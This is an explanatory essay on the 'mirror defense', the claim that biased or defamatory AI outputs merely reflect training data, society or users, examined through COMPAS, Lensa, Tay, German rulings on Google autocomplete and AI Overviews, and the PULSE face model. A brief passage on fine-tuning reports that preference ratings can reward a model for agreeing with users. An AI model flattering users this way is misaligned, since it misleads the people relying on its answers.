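# The mirror defense: when "the model only reflects its data or its users" excuses an output

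## What the mirror defense claims

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces something offensive or discriminatory, its makers often reply that the output only reflects data, society or users. The mirror defense is the claim that the model's maker is therefore not at fault for the output. A model, in this field, is a program that gets its behavior from examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote, which makes the comparison with a mirror appealing. The source, meaning whatever the output supposedly reflects, may be a training set, a population, a body of opinion or a single user.

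The data version of the defense is that a model's output reflects the material it learned from. In 2022 the company Prisma Labs added "magic avatars", a feature that turned users' selfies into painted portraits, to its photo app Lensa. One reporter found that the app showed her male colleagues as astronauts and warriors but showed her, an Asian woman, topless or barely dressed. Prisma had built the feature on Stable Diffusion, an image model whose developers trained it on more than five billion captioned pictures from the web. The company explained that the model had learned from unfiltered internet content, and so it "reflects the biases humans incorporate into the images they produce" (quoted in Edenberg and Wood, 2023, *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*).

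The society version of the defense attributes the output to the world the data describes. American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate the chance that a defendant will offend again. In 2016 the news outlet ProPublica reported that the program was biased against black people. Northpointe, the company that sold it, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of a new arrest for black and white defendants. On that view, the gap in scores between the two groups came from a gap in arrests.

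The user version of the defense puts the blame on whoever was typing. Microsoft put a chatbot named Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it posted racist and antisemitic messages. The company blamed a coordinated effort by some users but also apologized for not foreseeing it.

### Five claims in one

The mirror defense sounds like a single statement of fact, but it depends on five claims: the output came from the source (the model's data or its users), the output matches the source, the source fairly represents the people or facts it stands for, the maker offers the output as a report, and the maker is therefore not answerable for it. Each of the first four claims can be true while the next is false.

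An output can come from its source without matching it. The philosopher Shannon Vallor gave an example in a New Humanist interview (2024). In a well-known puzzle, a traveler must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river without letting one eat another, which takes several crossings. When researchers asked the language models of the time how to take just one goat across in a boat, the models also proposed several crossings. The pattern plainly came from the training text, yet hardly anyone who wrote that text would have answered the simple question that way. The closeness of outputs to their source is called descriptive fidelity. It is commonly lost through amplification, in which a pattern is stronger in the outputs than in the source, as happened with the image model PULSE.

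A model can also match its data exactly when the data are a poor record of the world. In 2012 a Boston startup launched StreetBump, an app that used phone sensors to detect potholes and report them to the city. *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* (Xiang 2024) points out that people in poorer neighborhoods were less likely to have the smartphones to run it. A map that matched the app's data exactly could still send repair crews to the wrong streets. Crime data have the same problem on a larger scale. Most programs like COMPAS predict arrests, because nobody has a record of who commits crimes. *Bias In, Bias Out* (Mayson 2019) cites FBI figures for 2017 in which police cleared only 45.6 percent of violent offenses and 17.6 percent of property offenses by arrest. It adds that black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but police have arrested black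 people for it far more often. A program that accurately predicts marijuana arrests will therefore be a poor guide to who uses marijuana.

Reporting also differs from endorsing, which means saying something in one's own voice or acting on it, rather than saying that other people hold or do it. In the interview *The AI Mirror*, Vallor discussed with Gordon (2024) a hiring tool that Amazon had trained on its own past decisions about applicants and staff. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club. The records may have accurately shown whom Amazon had favored, and a statement that the company had favored men would have been a true report. But the tool ranked applicants, and a ranking is advice about whom to hire. Xiang applies the same distinction to courts, where predicting who will be re-arrested is a descriptive task and deciding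 whom to hold without bail is a normative one. She traces many of the harms of AI to confusing the two.

Even an honest report can leave its maker answerable. A newspaper that quotes a libel word for word may have to pay for printing it, and the German courts faced a similar question over Google's autocomplete suggestions. Edenberg and Wood argue this way against Prisma. They accept that the web is full of misogynistic pictures. That was well documented, they reply, so training a model on the web unfiltered was a deliberate human choice with a predictable result. (Other people made that particular choice, since Prisma took over a finished model. Prisma chose to sell portraits made with it.)

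The mirror defense can fail without the maker being at fault. If an output does not match its source, the maker loses this defense but may have others, such as having taken every reasonable precaution.

### Between the source and the output

How good the excuse is depends largely on what happens between the source and the output, and on who decides that. For a chatbot, the process is roughly as follows.

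The developer first assembles text from web pages, books, computer code and forum posts. It decides which languages to collect, which sites to skip, how often to train on an encyclopedia compared with a comment thread, and whether to remove pornography and abuse. Even a very large collection is lopsided. Vallor told Gordon that digital text overrepresents men, English speakers, the Global North, the wealthy and people who got online early.

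Next comes training to predict text. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that could come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, so that the word that really did come next gets a higher probability. The standard penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right word. Suppose that in the training text some sentence about a city's best football club ends with "United" 70 times in 100 and with "City" the other 30. If the model gives "United" the probability *q*, its average penalty is

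−0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*).

The average loss is smallest at *q* = 0.7, where it is about 0.61, and rises to about 0.76 at *q* = 0.9. So training pushes the model toward the frequencies in its data, and at this stage the model almost literally mirrors that data. The developer still makes choices, such as the size of the model and the length of training, but they mostly affect how closely the model matches those frequencies.

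Developers rarely offer the public a model in that state. They fine-tune it first, training it further on a smaller body of chosen material. Often they show human raters two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and adjust the model toward the preferred kind of answer. Training that had moved the model toward what people wrote now moves it toward what raters prefer, under guidelines that the company wrote. Ratings can reward agreement with the user, as OpenAI found with its model GPT-4o. Developers also use this stage to teach the model to refuse certain requests, and Edenberg and Wood note that the model may come to associate marginalized groups with forbidden content as a result.

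The company that runs the product, which may not be the one that trained the model, then adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user usually does not see. These instructions cover tone, subjects to avoid, and how readily to go along with requests, and changing one sentence in them can change many answers.

Finally, the software has to pick one continuation to show the user, based on the probabilities the model assigns to all of them. Operators can adjust this choice by setting the temperature, *T*. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At *T* = 1, the output is "United" 70 percent of the time, as in the data. At *T* = 0.5, it is "United" about 84 percent of the time. If the operator has the software always pick the most likely continuation, "City" never appears, even though 30 percent of the text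 favored it and the training worked as it should.

The same steps also count against the claim that a model only reflects its users. Users can only get a chatbot to say what its maker has left it able to say and has not made it refuse. Some of Tay's messages were phrases that users had told it to repeat, but Microsoft had released a bot that would repeat strangers' phrases in public.

### From "is" to "ought"

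David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals begin with statements about what is and slide into statements about what ought to be, without explaining the step. Philosophers usually draw the lesson that descriptive premises alone never yield a normative conclusion. The argument also needs a premise about what is good, owed or permitted.

Prisma's explanation has a gap of this kind. It moves from a description, "The web contains many sexualized pictures of Asian women", to an evaluation, "Prisma did nothing wrong when it sold sexualized portraits to its Asian customers". That step needs a premise like "a portrait app ought to return whatever its training pictures contain", which few people would accept once they saw it written down. For a search tool in a newspaper archive, the corresponding premise is quite plausible, because a historian wants the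 old prejudices left in. The missing premise is therefore sometimes true, but each case needs its own argument about what the product is for.

Hume's point applies to critics too. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, cite American employment figures in which women made up 7.8 percent of aerospace engineers and 97 percent of speech and language pathologists. Both figures are far from women's share of the population, but neither shows by itself that anybody did wrong. Showing wrongdoing requires a moral standard and facts about how the numbers came about. The history of discrimination against women at work is one such fact, and it gives more reason to be suspicious of the engineering figure.

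### Biased by what standard?

Danks and London define bias as deviation from a standard, so the word "bias" settles little until someone names the standard. The same thing can deviate from one standard and meet another. In statistics, the standard is the true value, and an estimator's bias is the difference between its average estimate and that value. Moral and legal standards work differently, but bias is still a deviation from them. Their plainest example is a self-driving car that has learned only from the streets of Pittsburgh. It may have no bias by the standard of Pittsburgh driving but plenty by the standard of driving across the United States, which is what its makers intended it for.

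Standards can also conflict. A developer whose model will help allocate health care might train it on data that show a fairer distribution than the real one, accepting statistical bias to avoid moral bias. If the law forbids using an informative fact about a person, the developer has to choose between a statistically biased model and an illegal one.

The quarrel over COMPAS was largely of this kind. In an invented example, groups A and B each have 100 people, and a "high risk" label means a 60 percent chance of re-arrest in both groups, while "low risk" means 20 percent. Group A has 50 high-risk people and group B has 20. In group A, 60 people will not be re-arrested, and 20 of them, or one in three, were labeled high risk. In group B, 72 people will not be re-arrested, and 8 of them, or one in nine, were labeled high risk. The labels mean the same thing in both groups, which was the standard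 Northpointe appealed to. Yet among people who are not re-arrested, those in group A are three times as likely to have been labeled high risk, and ProPublica had complained about a gap of this sort. Xiang recounts that researchers soon proved that a model cannot in general meet both standards when the groups have different base rates.

In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished three kinds of bias by where they come from. Pre-existing bias comes from society, technical bias comes from the system's constraints and workings, and emergent bias appears only once people use the system in a particular setting. A booking screen that shows a few flights at a time has a technical bias toward whichever airlines the sorting rule puts at the top. A self-driving car trained in America and then sold in Britain would have an emergent bias. The mirror defense accounts only for pre-existing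 bias. When a pattern found in 70 percent of the text appears in 100 percent of the answers, the bias is technical, and society does not explain it.

Edenberg and Wood see a danger in this kind of sorting. If "bias" covers every deviation from every standard, no system will ever be free of it, and those who resist change can dismiss the public demand for unbiased systems as impossible to meet. And once an analyst has labeled a bias as pre-existing, the company can blame society and do nothing more. Edenberg and Wood see more promise in talking openly about justice, though they concede that people disagree about what justice requires and that companies could use the disagreement as an excuse. They respond with an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, that some convictions, such as that racial discrimination is unjust, are so firm that a theory of justice must be revised or rejected if it conflicts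 with them. The worry about deflection is fair, but it counts mostly against people who leave their standard vague. "Biased, because men got astronauts and women got pornography" is a precise complaint and no weaker for being precise.

### The case for a faithful mirror

A better version of the defense than any of the company statements above is that a faithful model serves the public by exposing an injustice that a corrected model would hide.

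Mayson makes this argument about criminal justice. All prediction, she writes, holds a mirror to the past. If police have arrested black people more often, an accurate forecast of arrests will be higher for black people, and so will a judge's hunch, though less visibly. She argues that going back to hunches would therefore replace a precise mirror with a cloudy one. Adjusting the program until the groups come out equal, when nobody knows the true rates of offending, would make it reflect neither the data nor any known reality. She would rather have officials run such programs in reverse, as diagnostic tools. Some developers had found that past arrests and misdemeanor convictions were weaker signs of future risk for black people than for others. This suggests that police had been arresting black people out of proportion to their offending, a clue that would be lost if developers evened out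 the figures beforehand. Mayson also cites a project that needed a model with its stereotypes intact, because it used machine learning to trace which adjectives were associated with which ethnic groups over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

None of this excuses a careless maker, and Mayson does not claim it does. She argues that if no data fairly represent serious crime, officials have no basis for predicting it, and they should not predict "any arrest" instead just because arrests are easier to count. If the data are sound, she wants courts to change how they respond to a high score, normally giving the person support instead of restraining them.

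Xiang, who heads AI ethics at Sony, partly agrees with her. Perfectly representative data would make the mirror accurate, Xiang writes, but the reflection would still be unflattering, which is a reason to study it. She grants that correcting bias matters less when the task is purely to predict, since society's prejudices are part of what the forecaster is trying to predict, but she wants bias corrected when models are used to make decisions. She also rejects the complaint that correction tampers with the truth. Every model is already an approximation built on approximate data, so in her view a developer who corrects for bias is repairing existing errors in the direction that fairness favors.

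Vallor's book *The AI Mirror* (2024) uses the same image as a criticism. In a passage quoted in the blog post *AI & relationships*, she grants that AI makes the scale of racism, sexism and other bias "impossible to deny or minimize with a straight face". But she objects to letting these systems decide whom to hire, police or treat, because they have only the past to work from, and a society that relies on them will repeat its old decisions under the name of prediction. She also thinks that no mirror is neutral, which challenges the word "only" in "it only reflects". The maker of a looking glass chooses the coating, she told Gordon, and the coating determines what the glass magnifies or distorts; developers similarly choose what an algorithm will amplify, play down or leave out.

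Vallor told New Humanist in 2024 that AI mirrors do not reason or understand at all, a claim that is hard to defend for the models of 2026. Her criticism of the defense does not depend on that claim and may be stronger without it, since a system that can work out things its training text never contained is harder to present as a mere reflection. Story (2024), in *Review of The AI Mirror*, thinks she undervalues the mirror. People have always learned about themselves from memoirs, rituals and histories, each of which shapes the image in its own way, and he wanted more on what AI can add to them.

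What people can learn from a faithful model depends on what they compare it with. Vallor and Xiang both discuss software that American hospitals used to identify the patients who most needed care. It used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. The health system spends less on black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the software ranked black patients too low, even though it reflected spending accurately. Researchers discovered the injustice by comparing its scores with a measure of how ill the patients were, and they could not have discovered it from the spending figures alone.

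## Google autocomplete in the German courts

Autocomplete suggests ways to finish a search while the user is still typing. Google added it to its German search engine in April 2009. According to JD Supra, a site that publishes articles by law firms, Google's help pages described the suggestions as "a reflection of the search activity of all web users" and of the pages in its index. A businessman soon sued, and German courts had to decide how far that description could excuse a false and damaging suggestion.

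*Google "Autocomplete"* (2013), a judgment of Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, or BGH), identifies the businessman only as R.S. He had founded a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics through network marketing, and he chaired its board. In May 2010 he noticed that when he typed his name into Google, it suggested adding "Scientology" or "Betrug" (fraud). He said that he had nothing to do with Scientology, that nobody had ever investigated him for fraud, and that no search result connected him with either.

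R.S. emailed Google to ask it to delete the suggestion "Scientology". Google replied that its software created the suggestions automatically and that it could not meet individual requests to change them (Raab, 2014, *Google Obliged to Delete "Autocomplete" Entries*). The day before that reply, R.S. and his company had obtained a temporary injunction, and both suggestions disappeared once Google had received it. But Google would not accept the order as final, so R.S. and his company sued for a permanent injunction and their legal costs. R.S. also sought compensation.

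Two courts in Cologne ruled against the plaintiffs, in 2011 and 2012. The judges reasoned that Google's software merely analyzed what users did and that users knew this, so nobody would read "R.S. fraud" as a claim by Google that R.S. was a fraudster. The appeal court accepted that the suggestion might convey that earlier users had typed these words together or that the words could be found in linked pages, but held that this was true and R.S. had to tolerate it. He had submitted a survey of how people understood such suggestions and wanted the court to commission an expert survey. The judges saw no need because they were ordinary users of the search engine themselves.

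The Cologne judges accepted a careful version of the mirror defense. They held that Google's only statement was a correct one about its users, rather than excusing a false statement because it came from users.

### From a search count to a claim about a man

The case depends on the difference between two claims, either of which can be true while the other is false. The first, "Many people have searched for R.S. together with the word 'fraud'," is about the people searching, who may be nervous customers, competitors, reporters or people who have confused him with someone else. The second, "R.S. has some connection with fraud," is about his business dealings.

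On May 14, 2013, in case VI ZR 269/12, the BGH overturned the Cologne decision because it thought that a user who sees "fraud" suggested after a man's name will conclude that there is a factual link between them. Someone looking for information expects the suggested words to have something to do with the subject, or at least thinks it possible. Google offers the combinations that people have entered most often, rather than random words from what the judges called an "ocean of data". It expects these combinations to help the next user, and they often do. Google also has a commercial reason to make the suggestions useful, because they attract users, who in turn attract advertisers.

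The German judges wrote that frequent word combinations help people because they mirror (*widerspiegeln*) real connections. But they disagreed with Google about what users expect from the suggestions. A user who types a footballer's name and gets his club, or a town and gets its weather, learns to trust the feature. When "fraud" appears after a stranger's name, the feature doesn't indicate that this suggestion has less basis than the others. Google could not easily argue that one suggestion was meaningless while promoting its suggestions as helpful.

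There is still a good deal to be said for the Cologne reading. "R.S. fraud" has no verb, and most people who type it are presumably asking whether there was a fraud. Anyone thinking of joining a network marketing company would be sensible to run that search, so the word could easily follow the names of honest companies too. For a user who reasons like this, the suggestion really is a report of what others have asked. How many users do reason like this is an empirical matter. The appeal court declined to commission a survey, and the BGH's reasons did not cite one either, so both courts settled the central fact of the case from their own sense of how people read. (The makers of Delphi, a program that gave moral verdicts, later faced a similar dispute over whether it was describing people's opinions or judging for itself.)

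The BGH also classed the suggestion as Google's "own" content. Users had typed the words, but Google's program had evaluated their searches, formed the combination and offered it to the public. Google therefore could not rely on the statutory protection for companies that merely store or pass on other people's material. Austria's supreme court agreed three years later, in OGH (2016), reasoning that a search company must answer for an algorithm it has developed itself.

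### A duty that starts with a complaint

Gesenhues, in *German Court Says Google Must Block Libelous Words Added Via Autocomplete Function*, reports that a Google spokesman called it "incomprehensible" that the company should have to answer for search terms entered by users. This is the user version of the mirror defense, and the BGH had partly accepted it. The judges agreed that defamatory combinations arise only when users search in a certain way, so writing and running the software was not wrongful in itself. They could fault Google only for failing to take precautions.

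They kept that duty narrow. A search company does not generally have to check its suggestions in advance, because that would make the feature impossible or unreasonably hard to run. Filters may be necessary and workable for some material, such as child pornography, but no filter can cover every way of damaging a person's reputation. The duty to check normally begins when the company learns of a violation. Once the person affected reports one, the company must prevent it from happening again. The law firm Fieldfisher welcomed these limits, arguing that search companies cannot and should not have to police the internet for wrongs that nobody has reported to them.

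For the appeal, the BGH had assumed that R.S. was telling the truth. It sent the case back to Cologne, where the appeal court ruled again on April 8, 2014. Raab reports that R.S. won an injunction against "Scientology" because Google had refused his request to remove it, but lost on "Betrug" because Google had removed that suggestion quickly and so had met its duty. The outcomes differed only because of what Google did once it knew about each suggestion. R.S. got no compensation because the judges did not think Google seriously at fault.

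That is a reasonable answer to the objection about users' searches, because it holds Google responsible for its own conduct. Google had earlier argued that it had no control over the combinations, according to *Germany*, a report by the European digital rights group EDRi. But Google already had policies for removing suggestions that involved pornography, violence, hate speech or terms that people often used to find pirated material, and it had removed both of the suggestions about R.S.

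This arrangement can still lead Google to remove accurate suggestions. Google cannot readily find out whether a stranger has committed fraud, so when he complains, the easiest response is to delete the suggestion. If he is a fraudster, his next customers lose a useful warning. German law generally requires people to put up with true statements about themselves, however damaging, but a search company that receives a complaint often has to guess whether the suggestion is true. The risk of losing accurate warnings is the best argument for leaving the suggestions alone, and the BGH's ruling reduces that risk without removing it.

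### Repeating a libel

Newspapers tried a version of the mirror defense long before anyone applied it to computers. In *Lewis v Daily Telegraph* (1964), Lord Devlin, a judge in Britain's highest court, explained that a publisher cannot put "it is rumored that" in front of a libel and then defend itself by proving that the rumor existed. It has to prove that the rumor is true. German criminal law similarly covers people who spread a damaging claim as well as those who make it, unless the claim is provably true.

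Under this approach, the Cologne judges had asked for the wrong proof, because the fact that many people had searched for "R.S." and "fraud" together showed, at most, that a suspicion existed.

The rule has exceptions, and *Lewis* shows why they are needed. Two newspapers had reported that the police fraud squad was investigating a company. The judges held that the reports could not mean the company was guilty, since sensible readers know that the police also investigate innocent people. In *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977), an American appeal court went further and protected a newspaper that had accurately reported a prominent organization's accusations against public figures, whether or not the newspaper believed them. Other American courts have been divided over that privilege. In English law, a 2013 act provides a narrower defense for an accurate and impartial account of a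 dispute to which the claimant was a party.

In cases like these, the reader learns who is making the accusation, the publisher does not take sides, and the public has some reason to know about the accusation. An autocomplete suggestion gave users none of this. It named no accuser and gave no date or number of searches, and R.S. had no chance to add a denial. The searchers may also have been asking about him rather than accusing him. If most of them were, there was no earlier libel for Google to repeat, and its suggestion may have been the first defamatory statement.

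A label stating what Google had measured, such as "Twenty of last month's 1,000 searches for this name included 'fraud,'" could have brought the suggestion closer to a true report. Some readers would still suspect R.S., as some suspect anyone under investigation, but they would be drawing their own conclusion from a correct figure.

### Suggestions that produce searches

Even a figure like that could mislead, because suggestions affect the searches that the software counts. The law blog Eyes on Ecom Law (2013) pointed out that the more people search for a rumor, the more likely it is to become a suggestion. The suggestion may also lead to more searches for the rumor, since a user who meant to look up a man's company and sees "fraud" beside his name may well click on it.

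Suppose that 1,000 people a month search for a name. Without any suggestions, 20 of them would add "fraud" and 19 would add "lectures". The software has room for one more suggestion and picks the more frequent word. The next month everyone who types the name sees "fraud", and one in ten of the 980 people who had not meant to search for it clicks on it out of curiosity. Those 98 extra searches bring the total for "fraud" to 118. Searches for "lectures" drop to about 17, because two of the people who wanted it have clicked on "fraud" instead. The lead of "fraud" has grown from one search to 101, and the suggestion has produced 83 percent of the searches that now appear to justify it. If the higher count moves "fraud" to the top of the list, where one in five people click on it, the total reaches 216.

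The numbers are invented, and how strong the effect was for R.S. is unknown, but the example shows how an accurate report can mislead. "Many people search for this name with 'fraud'" is true every month, and increasingly so, even though only 20 people ever had the idea on their own. The process would also have been easy to start deliberately. If only 18 people had thought of "fraud" unprompted, a competitor could have made the other two searches. R.S. and his company told the Cologne court about attempts at manipulation, but the judges did not think these affected what the suggestions meant.

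A search company can reduce the effect of its suggestions on its search counts. It can exclude searches that began with a click on a suggestion, or hide a suggestion from a random sample of users and count how many type it anyway. Neither method removes the effect completely, because people who have seen a suggestion talk about it and others then search for it unprompted. The company still decides whether to use these methods, and that decision affects what can be learned about the public from the counts.

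### Chatbots and AI summaries

German courts have recently had to apply these ideas to systems that write whole sentences. In August 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted on the social network X that a large share of the campaign group Campact's money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money. Hamburg's regional court, in LG Hamburg (2025), banned the claim and held that xAI had adopted Grok's statements as its own by presenting them on its account. It made no difference that software had written them. The judges thought that users would give them particular weight, because Grok itself described its answers as based on facts. The decision is weak as a precedent, since xAI submitted nothing to show that the claim was true. (The later lawsuits over Grok's images concern what users asked it to make.)

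*Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the higher regional court in Hamm ruled against a cosmetic surgery clinic whose website chatbot had credited the clinic's two directors with specialist titles they did not hold. The judgment was not yet final. Neither case required the BGH's long argument about what users read into two words, because the chatbots had made plain assertions.

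The ruling that deals most directly with the 2013 judgment came from the regional court in Munich on May 28, 2026. LG München I (2026) concerned AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes at the top of Google's search results. Two Munich publishing companies complained about the summary that appeared when someone typed the name of their online shop followed by "Betrugsmasche" (scam). Google did not dispute that its own autocomplete had offered that word. The summary began with "Yes", described the business as known for dubious practices, listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers on what to do. Its first source, a law firm's warning about other companies, did not mention the publishers.

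Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, and that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that the chance to disprove a statement by further research does not normally excuse whoever made it. They compared the summary to a newspaper headline, for which the publisher is liable even if the article inside corrects it. Following the links may not help users much either. *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (The Decoder, 2026) cites an analysis by the startup Oumi, which found that 91 percent of the answers in AI Overviews were correct. The linked pages did not support 56 percent of those correct answers.

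LG München I went further than the BGH had in 2013. In the BGH's autocomplete case, Google's fault lay mainly in not acting on a complaint. The Munich court held Google directly responsible for its AI summary because the summary was a new answer, whereas an autocomplete suggestion was only part of a question. The court also saw less need for leniency, because people can use the web perfectly well without AI summaries and Google can check a summary against its source pages without investigating third parties. The judges left open whether the duty to check begins only with a complaint, since the publishers had complained by email and again through Google's own form. But they refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the false claims, so a narrow duty could have left them with nobody to sue.

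After the ruling, Google told The Decoder that its summaries "are designed to reflect the information that exists on the web". But the Munich summary did not match its sources, because the software had mixed up different companies. The defense had a stronger factual basis in R.S.'s case, where the suggestions may well have matched what people typed. Google lost that case because users took a record of searches for a fact about him.

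A summary that faithfully repeats a false accusation from another website is a harder case. The Munich court faced a similar problem with the claims that the publishers ignored letters and could not be reached by phone, which may have come from customer reviews. The judges held that reviews by unknown users did not prove such claims, and that Google had made the claims its own by rewording them. They reasoned that the phrase "known for", which looks like a report about reputation, implies that many people know of the practices but also passes judgment on the business. They treated the whole sentence as an opinion and banned it because it rested on a false connection with other companies. They gave Google's freedom of opinion little weight, since an algorithm had produced the text and it did not express anyone's conviction. The mirror defense makes it harder for a company to claim that freedom,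 because a company that insists its software only reflects others can't easily say the output expresses its own opinion.

In September 2025 the regional court in Frankfurt rejected a complaint by doctors about an AI summary of a surgical procedure because the text, read in full, was "ultimately not false", PPC Land reports. The judges added that a false summary might break competition law.

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took a much more favorable view of Google. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected that AI summaries named its brands when users asked for cheap imitations. The judges found that ordinary users see such a summary as a new format for search results and do not expect Google to write content of its own. They held that Google did not steer the text, since what appeared depended on which published information matched the query.

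The Berlin and Munich rulings conflict less than they appear to, because they mostly answer different legal questions. The Berlin case was about trademarks, and a company infringes a trademark in this way only if it uses the sign in its own commercial communication. The perfume company objected to any mention of its brands, whatever the source, so the accuracy of the summaries was not the issue. A court could find that Google was not advertising imitation perfume and still hold it responsible for calling an honest publisher a fraud. But the two courts do disagree about control, since the Munich judges thought that only Google could influence the algorithms, while the Berlin judges thought that Google had no decisive influence on the result. The Berlin view is hard to accept, because the judges themselves noted that the model follows the system's instructions on how to summarize the pages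 it retrieves, and web publishers do not write those instructions. In June 2026 Google said that it would appeal the Munich ruling, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

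## How the PULSE image model exaggerated its training data

In June 2020 a Twitter user gave a heavily pixelated photograph of Barack Obama to PULSE, a Duke University program that turns blurred faces into sharp ones, and got back the face of a white man. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't)* (2020) reported that the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also came out looking white. PULSE's makers thought the bias probably came from the training photographs, which is the data version of the mirror defense. Researchers could test that explanation unusually well because they could change the program and the photographs separately.

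### A search for a matching face

PULSE turns a picture of 256 pixels (16 by 16) into one with more than a million. Each blurred pixel is replaced by 4,096 sharp ones, so a vast number of different faces would shrink to the same blur. Earlier programs were built to produce the average of all those faces, which keeps the error per pixel low but looks smeared. In *PULSE*, Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) set out to find a single realistic face instead.

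They used StyleGAN, a face generator that researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained on portraits from the photo site Flickr. StyleGAN turns a list of numbers into a picture of a face, and a small change in the numbers makes a small change in the face. PULSE starts from a random list, generates the face, shrinks it and compares the result with the blurred photograph. It then adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference, and repeats this 100 times, which takes about five seconds. In symbols, it looks for a list *z* such that

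‖*DS*(*G*(*z*)) − *I*‖ ≤ *ε*,

where *G* is the generator, *DS* is the shrinking step, *I* is the blurred photograph and *ε* is a small tolerance. The search stays close to the kind of lists that StyleGAN met in training, since other lists tend to give distorted faces or no face at all.

An image can meet this condition without showing the person in the original photograph. The white man's picture met it because it shrinks to nearly the same pixels as Obama's; at that size, a pale face in shadow can look like a darker one in bright light. So PULSE's output matched the blurred picture, which was the only kind of faithfulness its makers had measured, but it got Obama's face wrong.

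The makers' tests were unlikely to reveal the problem. Raters gave PULSE's faces 3.60 out of 5 for quality, against 3.74 for real photographs and 2.92 for the best rival program, but nobody asked them whether a face resembled the original person. The test photographs showed celebrities, almost 90 percent of them white. After the complaints, Menon and colleagues added a section on bias and a model card, a standard sheet describing a model's uses and limits. They wrote there that the face version was purely an art project and that nobody should use it to identify people.

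### The argument between LeCun and Gebru

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, responded to the Obama picture on June 21 by tweeting, "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased." He said the generator had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. He said he wanted people to know the cause so they could fix the problem. So he was offering a diagnosis, which becomes a defense only when someone adds that the maker did nothing wrong.

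Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied to LeCun, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." She pointed him to a tutorial she had just given, where, according to VentureBeat, she argued that fairness involves society as well as data sets and mathematics. Deborah Raji, a researcher in AI accountability, told The Verge that it was astounding negligence not to have tested for this, given that people of color exist. Her objection holds even if LeCun was right about the cause, because a few trials on darker faces would have revealed the bias. LeCun had also tweeted that bias does more harm in a product than in an academic paper. Raji answered that research sets the norms for products, and LeCun said he had never suggested otherwise.

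On June 22 LeCun clarified his position in a thread of 17 tweets. He listed five causes of bias: the data, the features a system uses, its architecture, the objective it is trained on, and how people deploy it. He said he had not written that systems are biased *only* when data is biased, but he maintained that the bias in PULSE clearly came from the data. He closed by asking for a less emotional discussion, which many researchers found condescending toward Gebru. She withdrew from the exchange.

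Andrey Kurenkov's collection of the tweets for The Gradient, an online AI magazine, includes two replies that bear on the mirror defense. Charles Isbell, a computer scientist, warned that blaming the data excuses the designer from looking for hidden assumptions in the algorithm. When LeCun recommended showing the network each category of example equally often during training, Alex Rubinsteyn pointed out that this would also be a choice about the algorithm.

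### Choosing the likeliest face

An invented example shows how an algorithm can add to a bias in its data. Suppose that 100 people, 80 white and 20 not, each submit a blurred photograph of themselves, and that the blur hides everything that would distinguish the two groups. Each photograph therefore has an 80 percent chance of showing a white person. A program could respond in at least three ways.

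| Rule for choosing a face | White faces produced | White people shown as white | Others shown as not white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the likeliest | 100 | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 |
| In proportion to the chances | 80 | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 |
| Each group half the time | 50 | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 |

Always choosing the most likely option removes the smaller group altogether, as with the football clubs "United" and "City", while sampling in proportion keeps it at 20 percent. The excuse "it only reflects the data" therefore holds only for proportional sampling. Better data collection would not fix this because, as The Verge noted, a set of faces that accurately represented Britain would still be mostly white.

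Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, show that the problem remains when the blur does contain a clue. Suppose a certain blur is twice as likely to come from a person who is not white. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the person is white is still

0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3,

so a program that always chooses the likeliest group still produces a white face. The clue would have to favor the other group by more than four to one to change the result.

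A good reason to choose the most likely answer is that it is right more often. In the example, it gets 80 people's group right, compared with 68 for sampling in proportion. That could be reason enough for a doctor who has to name one diagnosis. It matters much less for a program that makes pictures of imaginary people, where nobody needs a single best guess. Menon and colleagues had themselves presented PULSE's ability to produce many different faces from one blurry image as a strength.

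As the table shows, sampling in proportion makes 16 mistakes in each group, but those are 20 percent of the white people and 80 percent of the others, so someone in Obama's position would still usually get a white face. Jalal and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. They also prove that if one group is a majority and blurring can hide who belongs to it, no program can both keep the groups' shares right and serve every group equally well. The half-and-half rule treats the groups equally but produces far too few white faces. It also requires somebody to define the groups. If a program with imperfect pictures sometimes confuses South and East Asians, it cannot be equally accurate for white people, for Asians as a whole, and for South and East Asians separately. Sampling in proportion needs no list of groups, and a user who dislikes the first result can run the program again.

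### Cats, dogs and retrained faces

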